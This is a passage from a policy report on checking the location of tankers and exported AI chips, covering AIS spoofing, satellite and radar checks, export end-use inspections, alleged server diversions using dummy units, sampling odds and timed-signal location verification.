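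Suppose a tanker is travelling at 12 knots, or about 22 kilometres an hour. In five minutes it should move about 1.9 kilometres. If its next report places it 9 kilometres ahead, the implied speed is about 58 knots, just below the limit. But the program still flags the report because it is about 7 kilometres from the predicted position. The program records an episode only if at least 70 percent of the reports in a 30-minute window fail a check.

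The program then compares neighbouring ships. If many ships' reported positions jump at once, the likely cause is an outside transmitter. If only one ship's does, the crew may be falsifying its position, or its transponder may be faulty. The researchers found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of counterfeit GPS signals. One, in the Red Sea where the MSC Antonia ran aground, was already active in January 2025.

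This method works less well against false tracks that imitate an ordinary voyage, as many now do. Other false tracks are cruder. Off Malaysia, Lloyd's List Intelligence found one ship that appeared to move in a perfect circle and another that appeared to go back and forth along a straight line. In the Black Sea, at least 12 sanctioned tankers broadcast coordinates that never changed, although even an anchored ship moves a little with wind and tide. h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026) reports that Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London noticed that all the frozen reports carried the same time, 08:13 UTC.

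Six of the 12 tankers appeared in two places at once. One of them, the Pirop, appeared both near the Bosporus and about 800 kilometres away on 27 August 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026). Analysts think these crews were mainly trying to avoid Ukrainian attacks. A deliberately false position is therefore weak evidence of what a ship was carrying, though these tankers were already under sanctions.

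Investigators can check a ship's reported position against the locations of the antennas that receive its radio signal, because the signal has a limited range. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks vessels, found tankers whose signals had reached antennas on land hundreds of miles from the ships' reported positions, well beyond that range. The ships must have been closer to the antennas than their reported positions indicated.

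### Looking for the ship from space

When a ship's track looks suspicious, an analyst can use satellite images to check whether the ship is at its reported position. Optical satellites take ordinary photographs, which need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. In radar images, a steel hull shows up as a bright mark on dark water.

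Global Fishing Watch used radar images to check the Tivy Gold, one of a group of tankers about 180 metres long. The ship was missing from eleven images that covered its broadcast positions in February, March and early April 2023. Radar detected it normally before, between and after the two suspicious periods.

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues tested the method on a far larger scale. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), published in *Nature*, they trained neural networks to find vessels in satellite images from 2017 to 2021, estimate their length and tell fishing vessels from others. They compared the radar detections with 53 billion AIS positions and classed a vessel as "not publicly tracked" if it appeared in the images but had no matching AIS report.

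A radar study found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, along with 21 to 30 percent of the activity of other vessels, mainly transport and energy ships. The radar detected more than 70 percent of vessels 25 metres long and more than 90 percent of those at least 50 metres long.

That second rate makes the Tivy Gold result very hard to explain by chance. Even if the radar missed one large ship in ten, it would miss the same ship in all eleven images only once in 100 billion tries, assuming the misses were independent. A single empty image is much weaker evidence, because at that rate it would happen one time in ten.

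The study still missed a lot. It covered slightly more than 15 percent of the ocean, although more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place in that area. It could not detect most boats shorter than 15 metres. The two radar satellites together passed over a given place about every six days, so they would often miss a one-day ship-to-ship transfer, but a six-week false track would overlap with about seven passes.

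An untracked vessel may also have a lawful reason to be absent from AIS. Many fishing vessels don't have to carry a transponder. Most of the untracked transport and energy ships were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS poorly, so some were probably broadcasting. For tankers and cargo ships, the 21 to 30 percent is best treated as an upper limit on the share of activity that crews hid.

An earlier test looked at the open ocean, where the *Nature* study had little coverage. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, estimated that vessels without AIS accounted for about 35 percent of longline fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10 percent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Because the rate varies this much by region, an estimate from one sea is a poor guide to another.

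### Matching the hull and the papers

If a satellite image shows empty water at a ship's reported position, the report is false, but the image doesn't show where the ship went. TankerTrackers.com, a company that follows crude oil shipments, has photographed thousands of tankers and built a visual search engine to identify them. The arrangement of pipes, cranes and hatches on a tanker's deck is useful for this because it is much harder to change than the name on the bow. Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* explains that the company's analysts find a tanker in a satellite image and compare its location there with its AIS signal.

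The same article lists port agents, ship brokers and vessel line-ups (ports' schedules of ships due to load or unload) as further sources. The people behind these sources have their own reasons to know which ship is at the berth, often because somebody has to pay for it. These sources can also identify the cargo, which a satellite image usually can't.

### The Skipper

US forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela on 10 December 2025. OFAC had sanctioned the ship in November 2022, when it was called the Adisa. At 333 metres long, it is among the easiest objects at sea for a satellite to find.

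SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) distinguishes three episodes in the tanker's 2025 track. On 5 July, the tanker's reported position jumped into a circle around an oil terminal on the Iranian coast for about half an hour. SkyTruth, an environmental group that works with satellite images, attributes the jump to outside interference.

A few hours later the Skipper's track became unrealistic again, and this time SkyTruth considers deliberate falsification very likely. A radar satellite passed over the reported position at 02:39 UTC on 6 July and detected no ship there. The track then led towards Iraqi waters, but TankerTrackers.com found the tanker at Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July. The ship also repeatedly reported that it was at Iraq's Basrah Oil Terminal, but the terminal's logs had no record of it, according to Kpler analysts cited in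 Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela*.

The Skipper broadcast accurate positions on its next voyage, to China and back. A long record of accurate positions therefore did not guarantee accurate ones on the following voyage.

From 27 October to 8 December, the ship appeared to drift off Guyana. Goodman and Biesecker (2025), in *Seizure of rogue oil tanker off Venezuela signals new U.S. crackdown*, describe an improbable zigzag in its track there. But more than a dozen satellite images showed it about 550 miles away, off the Venezuelan city of Barcelona. ABC News' *Satellite images suggest seized tanker 'deliberately' manipulated location data* (2025) reports sightings at Venezuela's José oil terminal on 14 and 18 November.

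Some clues came from the ship's own broadcasts. Pole Star Global's *Tracking the Shadow Fleet* found that the ship's reported draught had changed sharply during earlier gaps in the signal, as it would after loading or unloading, although no port call explained the change. A ship that hides its position may therefore still reveal that it has taken on cargo.

Accounts of the last weeks don't fully agree. BBC Verify, in an article reposted by the Safety Critical Systems Club, found no declared position after 7 November, while SkyTruth followed a false track until 8 December. Tracking services use different receivers, which may explain the difference.

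The loading date is also uncertain. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude* puts the loading of about 1.8 million barrels in November, but gCaptain's *U.S. Seizure of Shadow Fleet Tanker Skipper Ends Years-Long Sanctions Evasion Run*, citing Kpler, puts it on 4 and 5 December.

The cargo is better documented. Goodman and Biesecker report that records from Venezuela's PDVSA show the ship left with about 2 million barrels, roughly half of them for a Cuban state importer. Bills of lading, the shipping documents that identify a cargo and its recipient, assigned about 1.1 million barrels to the Cuban company. Kpler says the ship transferred about 200,000 barrels to another tanker, which would leave the 1.8 million barrels that the Justice Department says it seized.

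US forces boarded the tanker *Skipper* about 360 nautical miles from its reported position. BBC Verify confirmed the ship's identity by matching a sign in the US video to a photograph from TankerTrackers.com. The public doesn't know how the US government found the ship, because the court order in *In the Matter of the Seizure of the M/T Skipper* (US District Court for the District of Columbia) allowed the government to redact details of its investigation. The government had a confidential informant, according to Baird Maritime's *US seeks ownership of oil tanker and 1.8 million barrels*. It still has to prove the spoofing and false flag alleged in the Justice Department's complaint.

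SkyTruth published its reconstruction after the seizure, when it was already clear which ship to study. Finding one false track among thousands before a seizure is harder, especially in waters where ships that aren't faking their positions also appear to be in the wrong place.

### Innocent gaps and impossible positions

In May 2026 about 120 ships appeared to be in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, travelling at nearly 50 knots. Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) attributes this to probable signal interference after Iranian attacks on neighbouring countries. An automatic check would have flagged all of the ships, even if none had falsified its own position.

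Interference became far more common after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Windward recorded 978,000 jamming events in the first quarter, 98 percent of them in the Middle East Gulf. It also reported that jamming affected more than 1,650 ships there on 7 March.

False positions can also make ships appear to meet when they haven't. In its second-quarter count, the company attributed 3.35 million apparent ship-to-ship meetings since the war began to jamming and spoofing. If the count runs to the end of June, that is about 27,000 a day, too many for a bank to investigate individually.

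Windward has also observed persistent jamming, meant to deter drone attacks, at all of Russia's oil export ports. A tanker loading there lawfully under the price cap may therefore show the same strange track as a sanctioned one.

Ships can also appear silent for innocent reasons other than piracy. Satellites can lose signals in crowded waters, and equipment fails. Some Western-affiliated tankers crossed the Strait of Hormuz without broadcasting during the war, according to Windward. JMIC (2026) warned in a naval advisory that AIS counts of ships in the strait could miss those with transponders off or signals disrupted.

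*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which searches AIS data for evidence of counterfeit satellite signals, acknowledges that AIS alone can't definitively establish the cause of an anomaly. Its method flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be errors in the data.

A ship that appears to sail in circles can be faking its position or receiving counterfeit GPS signals. Lloyd's List Intelligence treats a perfect circle off Malaysia as a sign that the ship is faking its position. *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from UT Austin's Radionavigation Laboratory, reports that counterfeit GPS signals made ships appear to circle in the strait. The tracks of nearby ships help distinguish the two cases. If fifty ships appear to circle, their crews are probably victims, but if only one does while those around it sail normally, an enforcer has good reason to pay for a satellite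 image.

A gap or an odd track justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove an offence. An insurer that refused every ship with one would turn away ships whose crews had hidden their position to avoid attack, and ships whose signals had been disrupted by interference the crew couldn't control.

### What carries over to chips

An owner who has diverted chips has the same reason to lie about their location as a tanker crew carrying sanctioned oil. A rule that relied on owners to declare where their chips are would therefore work best on the companies least likely to divert them.

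Declarations still have some value because they give investigators a specific claim to disprove. Investigators could compare the Skipper's reported position off Guyana with a satellite image, but if the ship had stopped transmitting, they would have had no reported position to check. Similarly, a signed statement that 500 servers are in a particular building in Johor gives an inspector an address and a number to check.

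Ships that report a false position are caught mainly because sensors outside the crew's control can detect them. Satellites can also detect a data centre, and its cooling equipment and power supply give a rough idea of its size. But the roof hides the servers, so an image can't show who owns them, whether they contain controlled chips, or whether some have been removed. A company could report that its chips were in the building when they were in another country, and the building would look the same from above.

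A chip's identity is also harder to check from a distance than a ship's. The appearance of a tanker's deck can reveal that the ship is using a stolen IMO number, but thousands of chips of the same model look alike, so someone has to get close enough to read the serial number. A serial number on a form is weak evidence because it can be copied from another chip, so a technical check has to establish which chip is responding as well as where it is.

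The nearest shipping precedent for checking a chip's location by timing its reply is the use of radio antennas to expose false tanker positions. An antenna can only pick up a ship's signal from a limited distance, whatever position the crew reports. Timing a chip's reply also relies on a physical limit, in this case how fast a signal can travel. Failed replies would need the same caution as gaps in AIS, since a server may be offline for repairs or have a faulty network connection.

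## Inspecting cargo and installed servers

Satellite images and trade records can expose a false report, but they rarely show what is in a ship's hold or a server rack. To find out, an inspector needs information good enough to pick the right ship or building and legal permission to go inside. Navies and customs services have years of experience with both problems from trying to stop arms shipments.

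### Fighter jets under sugar

In July 2013, Panamanian officers acting on a tip about drugs stopped the North Korean cargo ship Chong Chon Gang as it approached the Panama Canal from Cuba. The ship had declared a cargo of sugar and was carrying about 10,000 tonnes of it. Under the sacks of sugar, the officers found 25 containers and six trailers of Cuban military equipment, including two MiG-21 fighter jets and parts for anti-aircraft missile systems.

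The officers boarded the ship because of a tip that was wrong about its cargo. They found arms, along with written instructions for giving the canal authorities a false declaration. The UN panel of experts on North Korea examined the cargo and reported in 2014 that no country had intercepted a larger arms shipment to or from North Korea since UN sanctions began in 2006. Evidence from the ship helped the panel identify its operator, Ocean Maritime Management, which the Security Council's sanctions committee listed a year after the search.

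Panama had clear authority to search because the ship was in Panamanian waters. Four months earlier, the Council had also passed a resolution requiring all countries to inspect North Korean cargo on their territory if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it contained banned goods.

### Boarding at sea

In the summer of 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni armed group, seized more than 750 tons of Iranian munitions from a dhow, a traditional cargo boat. The shipment was bound for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital. US Central Command announced the seizure on 16 July and listed missiles, warheads and drone engines among the cargo. The National Resistance Forces credited their own intelligence branch with finding it. They are allied with Yemen's internationally recognised government, which can police its own waters, and the Security Council has banned arms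 supplies to the Houthis since 2015.

To board a ship on the high seas, a navy normally needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies, unless the ship is stateless, as smugglers' dhows often are. In January 2024 US Navy SEALs boarded an unflagged dhow off Somalia and found Iranian-made missile parts. Two SEALs drowned during the boarding. An American court later sentenced the captain to 40 years in prison.

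North Korea sent arms to Russia on validly flagged ships. In October 2023 the White House published satellite images of the Russian ship Angara, which had carried containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunai, in Russia's far east. The White House estimated that North Korea had already sent more than 1,000 containers of equipment and munitions. A group of governments that monitors the sanctions later estimated that North Korea delivered up to nine million artillery shells and rockets in 2024.

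Foreign governments could see the ships but had no lawful way to stop them. A 2017 Council resolution calls for inspections of suspect ships on the high seas only with the flag state's consent, and the flag state was also the buyer. The ships sailed directly between the two countries, so they never had to enter the waters of a third country that might have searched them.

### The end of the UN panel

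The panel that examined the Chong Chon Gang shut down at the end of April 2024 because Russia had vetoed the renewal of its mandate on 28 March. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for renewal, and China abstained. In one of the panel's last investigations, its experts travelled to Kharkiv and determined from debris that a missile Russia had fired at the city was North Korean.

The sanctions remain in force, but they have lost their independent investigators. The panel's eight experts worked under a Council mandate, so they could ask any UN member for shipping records or access to seized goods. Banks and governments outside the Western alliances could cite the panel's reports as UN documents. The experts included Russian and Chinese nationals, which made the panel's findings harder to dismiss as one side's accusations.

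Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to do similar work. Its members can share intelligence with each other and publish without Russian or Chinese agreement. The team published its first report, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, in May 2025. But it has no UN mandate, so a country such as Panama has no duty to cooperate with it. Russia also rejects its findings.

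No international panel of this kind has ever existed for chips. BIS and the companies that sell the hardware do the inspections, and both have an interest in the result.

### How an end-use check works

An end-use check may take place before BIS grants a licence, to establish whether the buyer is genuine, or after shipment, to establish whether the goods arrived and are in use as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes the process in five steps:

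1. A BIS specialist picks a transaction after searching shipping, licensing and intelligence records.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the person making the visit arranges it through the US embassy.
3. That person goes to the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
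5. If the result is bad, the specialist adds the company to a watch list and may open an investigation.

A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the rules. An unfavourable one means the inspector found signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong place. The rating is "unverified" if the inspector couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or had no office at the address.

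Most inspectors are BIS export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates. BIS special agents and other US government staff can also inspect. This flexibility worried GAO, the audit office of Congress, when it studied firearms exports. Some inspectors came from the International Trade Administration, a Commerce Department agency that promotes American exports, and BIS had given them no guidance on qualifications or impartiality.

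None of these inspectors can enter a foreign building without permission. Because a data centre is always on some country's territory, inspectors are in much the same position as a navy that needs a flag state's consent to board a ship. BIS can respond to a refusal by restricting future sales. If the host government blocks a check for 60 days, a policy from October 2022 lets BIS put the company on its Unverified List, which adds conditions to new shipments. After 60 more days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. That threat matters to a company that wants to keep buying, but much less to a front company that has already sent its chips to China.

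### Officers and checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, which ended that September, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them took place before shipment. The checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips.

Export control officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers that June, while a bill reproduced on congress.wiki gives 11. With 12 officers, each would have averaged about 135 checks in the year, or two to three a week, often in several countries.

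The overseas staff seems to have grown since then. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials abroad and wanted 65. The 25 may include people who aren't export control officers, so the increase from 12 could be smaller than it looks. Kessler also asked for money to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The new posts may be hard to fill, since Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20 percent at the bureau.

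China and Hong Kong received about 9.35 million American exports between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years, and BIS selected 642 of them, or about one in 14,600, for a check after shipment. That ratio isn't very informative, because most of the exports were presumably ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. More worryingly, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) found that 99 of the checks were still open months or years later and that inspectors had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases with bad results, specialists had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list.

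BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The auditors replied that these checks are still the main way BIS confirms that exports haven't been diverted.

The May audit, which covered exports that might reach Russia or Belarus, raised doubts about how BIS picks its targets. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked at transactions up to 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. A server shipped that long ago could have moved several times since. Of 157 sampled checks, 111 had no shipping records or inspection evidence in the main case system. For seven of these, specialists couldn't find any documents, including the inspector's own report.

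BIS rated 544 of its 676 Russia-related checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Careful inspectors could have produced that 80 percent pass rate. The State Department's checks on exported arms also find most buyers compliant, with unfavourable results in less than a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But a favourable rating is only meaningful if the inspector could have told a real server from a fake one.

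### The Supermicro warehouses

The alleged diversion of Supermicro servers reportedly continued despite repeated inspections. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. The prosecutors allege that the three men used a South-East Asian company as the supposed end user of about $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China. They haven't charged Supermicro, which says the men deceived it.

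Supermicro's compliance staff held up some shipments and started audits as the buyer's orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest the buyer had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor for an audit that began in late 2024.

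A stricter audit followed in August 2025. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines, in place of servers already in China. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, forklift operators and a shuttle bus to the hotel. Gerut also reports that Supermicro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, allegedly enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for.

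The audit recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses. The number of dummies among them is unclear because the Justice Department alleges thousands while Gerut mentions hundreds. When Sun told Liaw the result, Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

In December, BIS sent its own inspector. On December 18, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing dummies in a warehouse. Prosecutors allege that they used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the BIS officer as "Michael", from the buyer's law firm, and answered questions.

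AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The date of the plea is slightly unclear. Freifeld (2026), in an article with the same title, reports that the court docket puts it on 8 October 2026, while EconoTimes describes a plea agreement dated 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea doesn't prove the allegations against Liaw or Chang.

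Even genuine servers would have been suspicious sitting unused in those warehouses, because a cloud company earns nothing from servers in boxes and they lose value as newer models come out. The shipments C4ADS found had an average value of about $268,000 per server, and at that price 2,107 servers would cost around $565 million. If they became worthless over five years, leaving them idle would waste about $300,000 a day. An inspector who found them all still packed should have asked why the buyer wanted more.

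### A staged site visit in Taiwan

In the Taiwanese case, the alleged deception concerned an inspection before the sale. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people. They charged eight of them, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, with breach of trust and forgery over the exports, according to Taipei Times (2026). The Nvidia employee, a manager surnamed Chang, is not the Supermicro manager of the same surname who is wanted in New York.

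Flying Tiger, the buyer on paper, ordered 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. For orders of about eight servers or more, Supermicro's Taiwan branch required staff to visit the buyer's site first. TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that the Nvidia manager and a Supermicro employee allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data centre without telling them that Flying Tiger had not leased enough space there. The manager then recorded the inspection as complete. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) adds that the site allegedly lacked the electricity and network bandwidth to run the servers.

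Prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers reached China. Fifty travelled through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight passed through Japan and Hong Kong, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The authorities seized the other 56 before they left Taiwan. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees.

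The servers arrived in three batches, so Supermicro, the seller, could have asked to see the first batch running before it released the second. It apparently didn't, though doing so might have limited the loss. BIS could make such a check a licence condition for large orders.

### Making a staged inspection harder

A surprise visit gives the buyer less time to prepare. The August audit allegedly took about 100 people to stage, and it would have been hard to assemble that many in a few hours. But BIS usually notifies the company or its government in advance, and host governments may insist on notice. A licence or sales contract could require the buyer to admit inspectors within a few hours of a call. Short notice would help less against a buyer who keeps dummies permanently in place, so inspectors also need a way to recognise them.

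Inspectors also need to be independent of the people who profit from the sale. In both cases, employees of the companies selling the hardware allegedly helped defeat the inspection. Sending a second employee isn't enough, because the Nvidia manager's colleagues in Taiwan allegedly saw only what they were meant to see. The compliance department, rather than the sales team, could choose an outside inspector and rotate the job among firms. The inspector could get the lease from the data centre's landlord and the power records from the electricity supplier, instead of accepting the tenant's copies.

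Power records would have been useful in the Supermicro case. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 2,107 eight-chip servers would draw roughly 24 megawatts, which is more than any ordinary warehouse can supply. A buyer could say that the servers were waiting for a data centre to open, but the inspector could visit the construction site.

The most direct way to expose a dummy server is to turn it on. An inspector could choose a server, have it connected to power, and run a calculation that takes a known time on a B200 or an H100. An empty replica would fail immediately, and a real server with cheaper chips would take too long. The test software should also read the serial numbers from the chips themselves, because a sticker on the case doesn't prove which chips are inside.

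Testing units takes more work than counting boxes, but an inspector would need to test only a few. If half of the 2,107 units had been dummies, testing five at random would have had about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. The August audit allegedly covered all 2,107 units but missed the fraud.

### How many servers to check

Random sampling can also detect missing servers. Suppose a company says it has 2,000 servers in a data centre but has diverted 200 of them, or 10 percent. An inspector takes the maker's list of serial numbers, picks 30 at random and asks to see those machines.

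The chance that the first server checked is present is 1,800 in 2,000. If it is, the chance that the second is present is 1,799 in 1,999, and so on. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives about a 4 percent chance that the inspector finds all 30 servers present. The chance of finding at least one missing server is therefore about 96 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the number of checks and the share of servers missing.

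| Share of 2,000 servers missing | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 percent | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 percent | 26% | 64% | 96% |

The chance of detecting a theft depends much more on the share of servers missing than on the size of the data centre. Thirty checks would also find a missing server about 96 percent of the time if 2,000 of 20,000 servers were missing. Small thefts are harder to detect, but 20 missing servers contain only 160 chips.

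These odds depend on the inspector choosing the sample. If the company suggests which rooms to visit, it can make sure all 30 servers are there. The inspector should draw the sample on arrival, from the maker's sales records rather than the buyer's inventory.

Inspectors also have to be able to tell real servers from dummies. If every missing server has been replaced by a dummy with the right sticker, an inspector who reads only stickers will find nothing missing, even after checking all 2,000. If the inspector recognises half of the dummies, a 10 percent loss is as hard to detect as a 5 percent loss without dummies, and the chance of detecting it with 30 checks falls from 96 to 79 percent.

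A missing server doesn't prove diversion, because it may be away for repair. If 1 percent of an honest company's servers were off site, an inspector who checked 30 at random would find at least one missing about a quarter of the time. The inspector would then need to see the repair records or the machine itself.

Passing an inspection also shows only that the servers were there on the day of the visit. They can be moved a week later, so inspectors have to return, but in July 2026 BIS had only 25 enforcement officials overseas to monitor every kind of controlled export.

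## How a chip's location can be checked

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in or near the place its owner reports. Researchers have studied it as a way to check chips without sending an inspector each time. Much of this work comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) compares satellite positioning, network addresses and timed signals. A later IAPS study, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), adds inspections, video and random recalls of chips.

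| Method | Source of the location | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | A receiver at the site | 3 to 100 metres | Poor reception indoors, and signals that are easy to fake |
| Internet address | Records that link addresses to places | Often a city or country | Traffic can pass through a relay elsewhere |
| Physical audit | An inspector, a camera or a returned chip | A building or rack | Costly, and often a single reading |
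| Timed signals | The delay before the chip replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Coarse, and only works when the chip is running and online |

The precision figures for satellites and timed signals are IAPS's.

### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites. It can be accurate to about 3 metres under an open sky, but it works poorly in data centres. The signals often can't get through the walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), and the equipment inside adds metal and radio interference. AI chips also have no GPS antenna, and IAPS expects chipmakers to be reluctant to give up space for extra hardware.

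An owner could put an antenna on the roof and run a cable to the servers, but the reading would show the location of the antenna rather than the chips. As with AIS, the reading would also reach officials through equipment that the owner controls. Faking the signal is cheap too, and IAPS cites researchers who did it for about $200.

Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast signals that carry proof of their origin, which makes them harder to forge. These signals could serve as an extra check for data centres near a border, according to an unsigned design note that draws on interviews with seven professors and has the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Owners would still have to install antennas to receive the signals.

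Looking up a chip's internet address is easier, because databases link blocks of addresses to places. But the address identifies a point in the network, which may be far from the machine. Many companies lawfully route their traffic through a relay in another country, and IAPS cites a demonstration that faked a network location for less than $120. An address in the wrong country is therefore a reason to ask questions, but a lookup can't reliably confirm that a chip is where it should be.

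### Physical audits without a visit

Avellar and Grunewald describe cheaper versions of an on-site inspection. Fixed cameras could watch the racks, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras watch nuclear material. Staff could also carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives them unpredictable instructions. Both methods would need safeguards against AI-generated video.

In a random return request, BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The deadline alone wouldn't show where the chip was shipped from, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier.

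Owners could probably cope with a few such requests, since data centres already swap out faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 percent, or roughly five chips, needed replacing each year. The embassies would have more to do, because they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and return requests as highly effective and video as moderately effective. These ratings are their own judgement and don't come from tests.

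A single inspection can also take place before the chips are smuggled. For the order of 2,400 H100s that CNAS described, a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips temporarily, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. Weekly checks would have revealed a problem soon after they left.

### Timing a chip's reply

Timed signals make frequent checks practical. Network researchers already used them to locate ordinary computers, a method that *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls active geolocation. Many versions of the method were designed to check whether cloud companies had moved customers' data abroad to save money.

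For AI chips, the method needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. It also needs attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The steps below combine the accounts in the IAPS report and the design note.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The server's ordinary processor receives the challenge and passes it to the AI chip, which usually can't handle the network exchange itself.
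3. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the ordinary processor sends the signed reply back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
5. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
6. The landmark converts that time into a maximum distance. If other landmarks do the same, the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

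The challenge must be new each time, or a machine near the landmark could replay an old reply. The signature ties the reply to one chip's key. Since the landmark does the timing, nobody has to trust the chip's clock. Keeping the shortest of the 20 times is safe because congestion and detours can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light in a vacuum travels about 300,000 km a second, and no signal can go faster. Because the challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, the limit is:

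maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km, or about 100 km over optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. IAPS describes data that travelled 11,050 km to get from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. The time the chip takes to sign the challenge also adds to the measured delay. If the landmark leaves that time in, the circle is larger than necessary, but the chip is still inside it. Subtracting an assumed signing time would shrink the circle, but the chip could then be outside it if it could sign faster than assumed.

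The fibre figure gives a smaller circle, but a radio or satellite link can carry a signal faster than fibre. The vacuum figure is safer because no link can exceed it. The table uses the vacuum figure to show how quickly a chip must reply to rule out a particular Chinese city.

| Landmark | City to rule out | Distance | Reply must arrive in less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17.3 ms |
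| Singapore | Sanya, on Hainan island | 1,980 km | 13.2 ms |
| Osaka | Shanghai | 1,360 km | 9.1 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou, in Fujian province | 255 km | 1.7 ms |

Suppose an owner reports that a chip is in Johor, near Singapore, and the chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds. Light can travel 150 km and back in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 450 km of the server, or within 300 km if the signal went by fibre. It can't be in southern China, which is about 2,000 km away. Even a 12-millisecond reply would have ruled out Sanya, on China's southern coast.

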